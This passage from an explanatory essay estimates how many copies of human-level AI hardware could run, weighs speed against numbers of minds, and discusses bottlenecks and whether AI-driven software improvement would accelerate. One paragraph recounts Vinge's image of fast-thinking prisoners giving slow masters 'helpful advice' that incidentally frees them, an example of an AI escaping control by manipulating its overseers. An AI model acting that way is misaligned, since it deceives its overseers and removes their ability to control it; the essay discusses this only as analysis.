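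The reply is that a partial emulation may be worth very little. Copying a person requires both a scan of the brain and a model of how its parts work, and even a perfect version of one is no use for this without the other. Even a nearly complete emulation could fail as a worker. If its connections never changed, it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then forget what it had been asked to do. If they changed in slightly wrong ways, it might come to resemble someone on a strong drug.

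Both arguments can be right. A better understanding of how neurons learn could improve an AI system long before it allowed anyone to copy a person. Emulations are much closer to the car with a missing ignition coil, and their number could still go from zero to as many as the available hardware can run. But they might have to compete for that hardware with AI systems that already do the work. The 2026 forum post puts human-level AI well before emulation. It estimates that even with very capable AI doing the research, the first human emulation would take at least another six months, and probably over a year, because tissue has to soak in chemicals and neurons in a dish need a month or more to mature.

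## How many copies existing hardware could run

By the 2026 forum post's estimate, one emulated person would need at least 10,000 H100s. Language models need far fewer chips. In the worked example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips serves several hundred users at once with a model that has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If language models reach human level before emulation does, their owners could run many more copies than they could of emulated people.

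The number of copies is still N = H/h, the available hardware divided by what one copy needs. For language models it is easier to count in tokens:

workers = tokens the hardware can generate per day / tokens needed for one person's working day.

One copy may do the work of several researchers, because it can write quickly and doesn't sleep. If a researcher's day takes 500,000 tokens, a copy that writes 35 tokens a second finishes it in four hours and does about six days' work every 24 hours. About 165,000 copies could then do the work of a million researchers.

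### The hardware that training leaves behind

The overhang described so far builds up while people wait for the software. Today's methods also create one without any wait, because the hardware that trained a model can run copies of it once training ends. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* gives this as a further reason to doubt that the change would be gradual.

Two rules of thumb give the size of the gap between training a model and running it. When a model with P parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2P FLOP per token. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another 4P. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6PD FLOP, and the same amount of computation could generate

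6PD / 2P = 3D tokens.

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, whatever the model's size. The computation used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 45 trillion. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is 90 million researcher-days. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could then do the work of 900,000 researchers for as long as the owner keeps running the model on them.

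The number is so large because the model is trained on so much text. A person reading 240,000 tokens a day would need about 170,000 years to get through 15 trillion. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, quotes a similar estimate for an actual model, with about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel at OpenAI, each producing ten words a second. The idealised model's chips could run about 400,000 copies at that speed.

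Most of what this calculation leaves out would lower the result. Chips reach a smaller share of their rated speed when running models than when training them, and Epoch AI assumes only 5 to 30% for running them. If a company gets 40% in training and 10% when running the model, the estimate falls from 900,000 researchers to 225,000.

Memory is the main reason for the difference. In training, the chips can process many tokens of a known text at once. A model that is writing has to finish each token before it starts the next, and each time the chips must fetch its parameters from memory again. When the chips serve many users together, they can use each fetch of the parameters for the whole group, but they also have to fetch a separate record of each user's text so far. In Epoch AI's example, this record takes up about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens. For 128,000 tokens, it would be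 about four gigabytes.

Long inputs are normal in research and programming, where an AI system may have to work with a whole project at once. Epoch AI estimated how fast Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, could run on all the latest-generation Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many, partly because they would have more input to process.

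In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI apparently used about as much computation for this as for the initial training of its Grok 4 model. Doubling the training computation in this way doubles the number of tokens the hardware could generate afterwards. But reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, so the work may also take more tokens.

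It is also a little optimistic to assume the hardware would be available. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research computing. A company therefore has more hardware than its last training run used, which raises the possible number of copies. But its staff are using the rest for experiments and will soon want to train the next model.

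### Twenty million researchers at one company

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day on the hardware it already uses to run models. If a day of one researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. They allow for the 500,000 figure to be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

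The figure for OpenAI's capacity follows an older calculation, Epoch AI's October 2025 *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them to run models. At low utilisation, those chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI checked this against an estimate of actual use. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and if they averaged 4,000 tokens and other software using OpenAI's models added a quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

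It then needed the number of tokens in a working day, for which it tried two methods. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours and implies 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may not achieve as much as a token of human thought. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, in tests by the research organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Eight times as many for a full day implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the methods, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (Dividing by Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain would have given only about 100,000.)

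The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are hardly independent. Chan and colleagues follow Epoch AI's method and use a similar token supply, and their estimate of 500,000 tokens for a day's work falls between the figures from Epoch AI's two methods.

By September 2026, the token supply figure was out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI had about four times as much hardware when Chan and colleagues published as when Epoch AI made its calculation. With models no bigger than GPT-5, that hardware could run 80 million researchers instead of 20 million.

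The figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day is even older, and updating it would probably lower the result. It comes from a set of AI research tasks that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. It is the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours, whether or not they accomplished as much as a researcher would have. People now use far more. Epoch AI infers from Meta's total employee usage in one month that each employee uses an average of about a million output tokens per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day on AI, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These employees still do part of the work themselves, though they may also get more than a normal day's work done. At 5 million tokens a day, even the larger token supply would support only 8 million researchers.

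Both calculations also leave out differences in ability. Epoch AI counts workers only for the tasks that its models could already do, while Chan and colleagues describe expert-level systems that don't exist yet and assume they will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The table shows how their estimate changes if that assumption is wrong, keeping their 10 trillion tokens a day. The last column uses Epoch AI's figure for the price of GPT-5, $10 per million output tokens.

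| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers | Cost of one researcher-day |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | $0.50 |
| 500,000 | 20 million | $5 |
| 5 million | 2 million | $50 |
| 50 million | 200,000 | $500 |
| 2 billion | 5,000 | $20,000 |

### If the first experts are expensive to run

Ord thinks the assumption about running costs could easily fail. Developers can improve a model's results by training it more or by using more computation each time it answers, for instance by having it reason for longer. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computation on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. If the first human-level system reaches that level by using 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Ord suggests that such a system might at first cost more than the people it could replace. Policymakers could then see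 it demonstrated, and safety researchers could study it, before it transformed society.

A hundredfold increase in running costs corresponds to the table's fourth row. It would greatly limit the copies' effect on the wider economy, because very few people earn as much as $500 a day. It would limit their effect on AI research less, because salaries there are high and 200,000 extra researchers would still greatly outnumber the existing staff. Running costs would have to be 4,000 times as high as Chan and colleagues assume to reduce the number of copies to 5,000, as in the last row.

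Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running language models on standard tests. The price of reaching any fixed level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year. But the price of running the best models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year, because they were getting bigger and reasoning for longer.

The first of these trends would matter most when an expert-level system arrived, since that system would probably be one of the best models of its time. However, the best models also do longer jobs than their predecessors, and a job that takes a person a week can reasonably cost more than one that takes an hour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore compared the price of AI with the cost of human labour on the same tasks. It found that, at the task length each new leading model could complete 50% of the time, AI's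 cost as a share of the human cost had not increased. Even when it excluded attempts that cost more than 1/32 of what a person would, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months.

This contradicts Ord, who found moderate evidence in METR's data that the hourly cost of the best AI systems was rising exponentially. If Redwood Research is right, the assumption that Chan and colleagues make has held so far, at least for software tasks. It may not hold for the first system that can do a researcher's whole job, because a company that badly wanted such a system could get it earlier by spending much more per task than it does today, at a price outside Redwood Research's trend.

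Even then, the high price might not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord with the example of a hypothetical system that can first do a complicated job for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained to imitate better ones tend to do especially well on tests but be more brittle in other uses.

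A more recent estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that, on five tests, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Part of that comes from cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes from better models, better ways of running them, and perhaps competition between sellers.

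Suppose the whole factor of nine is a reduction in computation, and a company's hardware triples each year. The number of copies it can run then grows about 26-fold a year, doubling roughly every two and a half months. A company that started with 200,000 software researchers would have about 5 million after a year. If each copy needed a lot of computation at first, the number of copies would therefore grow very quickly rather than jump overnight, and these systems would be impressive but scarce for perhaps a year or two.

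A single improvement could also suddenly reduce the computing needed to run each copy. In distillation, developers train a new model to give immediately the answers that an older one reached only after long reasoning. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeating this step. Its final version had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it played without searching. Ord isn't sure that the method would improve language models very much. If it did, an expert-level model that needed a lot of computing might have a successor that needed far less within months, and the number of copies would jump when the successor was ready.

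### Machines that already have something to do

Companies build data centres because they have work for them, unlike in the opening example, where a million computers were available when the software was finished. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were probably installed and running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. Even with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the leading developers probably used less than half of the total. Companies used much of the rest to select what people see on social media, make pictures and videos, or run models from smaller developers.

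The total is now much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has since been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, all the chips sold by the end of 2026 will have the combined computing power of more than 50 million H100s.

The world's hardware could run tens of millions to billions of AI workers if all of it were available. The Nvidia chips in the Kimi example made up about 40% of that hardware at the end of 2025. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, those chips could do the work of 3.5 billion researchers with short inputs or 86 million with long ones. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of leading models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models.

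But the existing hardware is already in use. Epoch AI writes that supply was tight in 2026 and that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%. It estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold. Running 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI would require all the computers that serve its customers, who provide much of the money to rent those computers.

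At $5 a day each, a million AI researchers would cost $1.8 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so this is less than a twentieth of its current annual rate. At 5 million tokens a day each, the researchers would cost ten times as much, or nearly half of that spending. In a similar calculation, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power.

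At first, a company might be able to run AI researchers without turning away any customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. Managers could switch some of the research computers to running AI researchers within days, although those researchers would then have fewer machines for their experiments.

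Getting other people's hardware takes longer but is quite possible. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of theirs, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The contract made a competitor's hardware available without new construction, which takes about two years for a one-gigawatt data centre.

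The owner of an expert-level system could also outbid most other users for computing. If the system does $500 worth of research a day on $5 of computing, its owner can afford to pay up to 100 times the present price, which people who make videos for fun can't. The owner would still need time to acquire the hardware, because prices would rise with each purchase and many existing contracts run for years. But computers already in use could be switched to the new work once it was worth more than their present work.

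### Weaker copies that run today

A different objection is that all this hardware already runs AI. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's providers process about 5 billion tokens a second. If there are eight tokens of input for each token of output, they write about 48 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is the work of almost 100 million researchers, ten times the number of human scientists. Science has not grown tenfold, but most of those tokens go into jobs such as summarising web pages, and many of the models could not do a researcher's job however many tokens they used.

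Christiano's argument implies that an expert-level system would replace millions of weaker copies instead of filling idle machines. The increase in useful work would depend on how much better the new system was than the old one. If the old system could already do most of a researcher's job, replacing it everywhere would make only a modest difference, even if the replacement happened in a day.

Defenders of the jump can answer with the earlier 100-step job, where halving the error rate raised the success rate from 8% to 28%. A software company can give such an improvement to every copy at once, which no one can do with human staff. If its hardware can run 20 million attempts a day, the old version finishes 1.6 million jobs and the new one finishes 5.6 million on the same hardware. If the company releases a slightly better version every few months instead of one new version a year, the same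 increase comes in several smaller steps.

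## What speed and numbers add

A company with enough hardware to run a million copies of a software mind could instead run fewer, faster copies, or use the hardware to develop a better system. A million ordinary researchers would achieve very different things from one researcher who thinks a million times as fast, even though both would do the same amount of thinking per day. One researcher more brilliant than any before would achieve something different again.

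Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary from the book's online reading group, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

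Speed is usually more useful than numbers. Somebody who works ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can also do a whole group's jobs one after another, without needing meetings. The summary discusses a possible exception, that groups combine people's different knowledge and approaches, but argues that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

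### How fast one copy can think

Surplus hardware can be used to run more software minds much more easily than to make each one faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, point out that more computing power can speed up thinking in depth, by running a chain of successive steps faster, or in breadth, by doing more at once. Language models read mostly in breadth, and today's models can take in several books within seconds, but writing needs depth because they produce one token at a time.

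| | Tokens per second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Person speaking, 150 words a minute | 3.3 | 1 |
| Person reading silently, 240 words a minute | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Typical leading model, writing | 50 to 100 | 15 to 30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, writing | over 1,000 | over 300 |

(The last is a small coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It runs on unusual chips from the company Cerebras.)

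These ratios overstate the machine's speed, because a model writes out reasoning that a person does silently. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, a copy that writes 70 tokens a second finishes it in two hours, about four times as fast as the researcher. If the day takes 5 million tokens, the copy needs twenty hours and is slower than the researcher, though it can work through the night.

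Adding chips makes one copy faster only up to a point, again because of memory. One of Nvidia's B200 chips can read about 8 trillion bytes a second. If a model's parameters fill 100 billion bytes, the chip can read them all 80 times a second, so it can write at most 80 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. Ten chips that each hold a tenth of the parameters could in theory write 800, but in practice they would write fewer because they would have to keep exchanging results. If the ten chips instead work separately and each serves fifty users at once, together they can write nearly 40,000 tokens a second. The owner can therefore run one copy at up to ten times the ordinary speed or 500 copies at the ordinary speed, and the 500 do at least fifty times as much work. Chips like those from Cerebras, which keep the parameters right next to the processors, make this trade-off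 less severe.

### Chips designed by the minds that run on them

The classic argument for a runaway singularity depends on what such minds would do for computing itself. An early version concerned numbers rather than speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the world's computer scientists halve the price of computing every four years, and that twice as many of them would halve it every two. Once the artificial computer scientists match the human ones in number, the price falls twice as fast, which makes it cheaper to add still more of them. Let c be the size of the whole community, x the computing power that a dollar buys and R the yearly budget for artificial scientists. Then

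dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = A · c.

The community grows by whatever the budget buys, and the price of machines falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. If the community stayed at its starting size, the price would halve every four years. With any budget above zero, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is about four and a half years away if a year's budget could buy machines equal to the entire human community at the starting price. It is eleven years away with a tenth of that budget and about twenty-one with a hundredth, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

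Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within the eleven years. He illustrated this by asking readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

Yudkowsky's version uses speed. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) supposed that computing power doubles every two years of the researchers' own experience. If the researchers run on the computers, this produces the halving series that Chalmers and Hutter later used, and computing power becomes infinite four years after the researchers reach human level. (Half of the total S is the same series without its first term of two years, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4.)

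Hanson had suggested that each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that even smarter minds would take longer to find it. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" was enough, without any extra smartness. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computing power is not smartness, and that the assumption of two subjective years per doubling needed a more detailed argument. He was right to ask for one, because if each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, it would still take two calendar years, and the doublings would not speed up. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked his web article setting out the argument as obsolete.

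The series also assumes that each cycle consists only of thinking. Suppose that three months of each cycle go into manufacturing the new chips, which is roughly how long an advanced chip spends in the factory, and that faster thinking can't shorten this. The doublings then take 24 months, 13½, 8¼, about 5½ and so on, approaching three months but never going below it. By the end of the fourth year there have been three doublings instead of infinitely many. Doubling every three months would still be a sixteenfold gain every year, far above anything in the history of computing, and could be fast enough to count as a singularity in the looser senses.

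### Vinge's dog and Hutter's society

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other. He also combines them in an example where every two subjective years produce minds that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Because each generation takes half as long as the last, an unlimited number would fit within four years. After ten generations, with a day and a half of those four years left, the minds would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, though there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

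Vinge's example of the dog concerns a mind that gains only speed. A dog that lived through a thousand years in an afternoon would have plenty of time to think about geometry, but it presumably lacks whatever lets people think about geometry at all. Vinge adds in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that things might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. The example is a reason to doubt that speed can supply a missing ability, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a mind already able to do research would achieve more if it ran faster, because people with more time do solve more problems.

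Vinge also thought that speed alone could be dangerous. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He is sure that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Three years for the prisoners would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

In Hutter's society of software minds, everything speeds up together, so the inhabitants notice a change only when they observe the outside world, which appears to slow down. If their speed grows hyperbolically, they experience an infinite amount of time before a fixed date outside, when the outside world appears to stop. People outside seem slower to them but no less intelligent. Those people may eventually be unable to tell whether the society is intelligent, because maximally compressed information is indistinguishable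 from random noise.

If a mind is sped up but its surroundings are not, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what any mind can extract from a limited amount of information. Some problems also have a best solution that more speed can't improve, so a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly would only play the same moves sooner.

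If the extra hardware goes into more inhabitants instead, no individual becomes faster or cleverer. The society will produce more inventions per year and might count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter doubts that this continues without limit, and he sees no clear connection between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent it is.

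Historical evidence supports the value of numbers more than Hutter does. A participant in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* observed that progress sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. Larger populations, writing and better ways of organising work must have caused most of that acceleration, so a group of minds can come to progress enormously faster without any of its members thinking faster.

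### The part that can't be hurried

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's description of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In his example, a dropped teacup seems to take several hours to reach the carpet, though a fall from table height would seem to take about one hour. A thesis that required an experiment would take longer than an afternoon, because laboratory equipment would not speed up with the mind.

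Computer engineers know the general problem as Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a fraction f of a job runs S times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent thinking and ten waiting for an experiment to finish. Researchers who think ten times as fast would finish in 9 + 10 = 19 days, about five times as fast. Researchers who think 100 times as fast would take 10.9 days, and even at a million times human speed they would take slightly more than ten. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole project can become at most ten times as fast. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) gives an example in which AI does 40% of the work ninety times as fast, but the whole job becomes only about 65% faster.

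Dario Amodei's forecast for biology fits this law rather well. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, an essay that disputes the forecast, quotes him as expecting AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. That is a tenfold gain, regardless of how many millions of researchers or how much speed the AI supplies. The essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the protein-structure program AlphaFold did a billion years of PhD work in one year. That much work would take the world's ten million scientists a century, but biology did not advance by a century, because finding a protein's structure is only one step towards, say, a medicine.

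Numbers meet a similar limit where people still have to do part of the work. Imagine a laboratory of 100 people in which AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks and does them without limit. All 100 people can move to the remaining tenth, which ten of them used to do, so the laboratory's output rises tenfold and stops there. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a more general formula. If L people work in research, AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ (between 0 and 1) measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another, research capacity can't exceed

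L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With α = 0.9, the limit is 10L if no kind of work can replace another (σ = 0) and 100L if σ = 0.5. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise concludes that AI's effect on a field depends on how many tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how strong the field's bottlenecks are. When α reaches 1, human labor is no longer a bottleneck, but experiments still take time.

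A standard reply to Amdahl, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes to a 1988 paper by Gustafson, is that people who get more computers take on bigger jobs as well as finishing the old ones sooner. If every experiment takes ten days, a million researchers can run a thousand at once, and they may end up knowing more than one researcher would after a thousand badly chosen experiments run one after another. This works only if there is enough equipment for a thousand experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that where computing power for experiments is scarce, an AI researcher isn't worth running unless its ideas are better than those of the best people.

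### A thousand researchers for a year

If science consisted of a thousand unrelated problems, a thousand researchers could solve in one year what would take one researcher a thousand years, but only one of them could work at a time if each problem depended on the solution to the one before.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why adding researchers differs from scaling up ordinary production. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a blueprint only has to be worked out once. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

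Economic models usually assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, which may be small. In a severe version, having n times as many researchers is equivalent to having the original number work n^0.4 times as fast. A thousand times as many researchers then gives about a 16-fold speedup, and a million times as many gives about a 250-fold one. A thousandfold increase in thinking speed would be worth far more than a thousandfold increase in numbers, at least for the parts of the work that consist of thinking.

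Trammell objects that even this formula allows any speed if the staff is large enough. To double the productivity of a robot factory, engineers would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes. He proposes that a field can use only a limited amount of research effort at any moment, and that the limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit, because engineers could then test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents, which Anthropic has developed.

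Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the technology did. A sudden abundance of artificial researchers could reverse that. Progress would then depend on how quickly they could raise the ceiling set by the technology. If the ceiling rose as fast as their effective numbers, it would never limit progress. If it rose more slowly, the acceleration would be weaker, or growth might settle at a higher but constant rate.

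Two obstacles limit how much extra chips and researchers can speed up AI research. A training run is a long sequence of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't make a single run arbitrarily short. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and keep up with one another's results. Ten people form 45 pairs, a thousand form about half a million, and a million form about 500 billion. Fred Brooks described this coordination problem for programming teams in 1975, and it is the reason adding people to a late project can make it later.

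The history of science seems to show strongly diminishing returns to adding scientists, but the evidence is hard to interpret. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* compared several lists of important discoveries and concluded that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read most of what other scientists write. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. He had published a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and each of his later experiments had to be much more complicated. He also doubted that a scientific community as small as that of the 1700s could keep up today's rate of progress. Either explanation fits the decline, but only the commenter's concerns the limits of working in parallel.

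Trammell suggests an experiment that could separate them. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. They could then see how large a group gets before additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. He writes that hardly anyone has studied the question.

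### What copies do better than colleagues, and worse

Copies of a program have advantages that no human team has. Each new copy can start with everything its predecessors knew, as Bostrom points out in a contribution to Edge. A program's owner can train one specialist, run ten thousand copies of it for a week and then stop them. A copy that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour job, so even a task that can't be split among workers finishes sooner. Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems can also share the adjustments to their parameters directly, so that all of them learn from what happened to one.

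In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people can think far more than they can communicate, so most of their conclusions stay in their own heads. Computers, he says, can send out results about as fast as they compute them. Solomonoff expected a machine with n times a scientist's capacity to achieve much more than n scientists, because its parts would have full access to one another.

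This is a good reply to Brooks, and it removes years of training. Trammell accepts that switching from human to artificial researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But that number would still have a ceiling, though a higher one, and sharing knowledge doesn't make a training run or a cell culture finish sooner.

It also makes copies more alike, so they make more of the same mistakes. Trammell writes that the biases of today's AI systems are highly correlated across instances. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* makes the same point about research teams. Each AI could match any individual human researcher, but the group could still do worse than a human group because none of the AIs had the best idea.

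The loss can be very large when many copies judge the same question. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging any number of their estimates is never more accurate than averaging 1/ρ independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging the estimates of a million copies is less accurate than averaging those of ten independent judges.

Tests on older models give evidence on both sides. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model attempt the same programming problems 250 times. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt, but at least one of the 250 attempts succeeded on 56%, so the attempts did not all fail on the same problems. The 56% figure depends on an automatic test to identify the successful attempt. When the researchers instead chose answers to mathematics problems by majority vote, more attempts stopped helping after a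 few hundred. Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that even different models often make the same mistakes. On one collection of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Trammell expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can alter an artificial network far more easily than a brain and could train copies to think differently. Those copies would no longer be identical, so they would share what they learn less easily.

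## Whether the first jump would feed on itself

Filling the available computers with copies of a new program produces a one-time increase in research. If the copies then make the program more efficient, the same computers can run more of them, and they can improve it again. But each improvement uses up one of the easier ideas, so progress keeps speeding up only if the copies' output grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

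Suppose a company's staff used to double the efficiency of its software about once a year, and the copies achieve the next doubling in ten weeks. The company can then run twice as many copies, and we can assume they do twice as much research per week. The table shows how long later doublings take if each requires 1.5, two or three times as much research as the one before.

| Doubling | 1.5 times as much research each time | Twice as much | Three times as much |
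|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2nd | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3rd | 5.6 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 10 | 34 |
| 5th | 3.2 | 10 | 51 |

All three columns start with the same jump. In the right-hand column, after two and a half years the company is back to about one doubling a year, and its progress keeps slowing. In the middle column, the jump leads to a faster but constant pace. In the left-hand column, all the doublings would happen within 40 weeks, so something outside the example has to stop them.

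The acceleration also depends on the company using the better software to run more copies. If it saved on computing instead, the doublings in the left-hand column would take 10, 15 and 22.5 weeks, as in the right-hand column.

### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues express this with a formula that economists often use for innovation. Let A be the quality of the software and E the research effort. Then

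dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while doubling software quality with the same effort divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

If AI does all the research, better software also means more effort. Chan and colleagues assume that E = kA for some constant k, so the growth rate becomes

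k^λ · A^(λ−β).

This increases with A only if λ is greater than β. They define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. r is roughly the number of times the software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. In the table, λ is 1 and r takes the values 1.7, 1 and 0.63.

The assumption that effort grows in proportion to A is easy to justify when an improvement reduces the computation needed to run each copy, since halving that computation allows twice as many copies. When the improvement instead reduces the computation needed for training, the company can train a more capable model, and it is much less clear how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume the gain is still proportional, but call this potentially questionable. Their formula also leaves out data and the computing that experiments need.

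### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their central estimates of r, from the history of three subfields of AI research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

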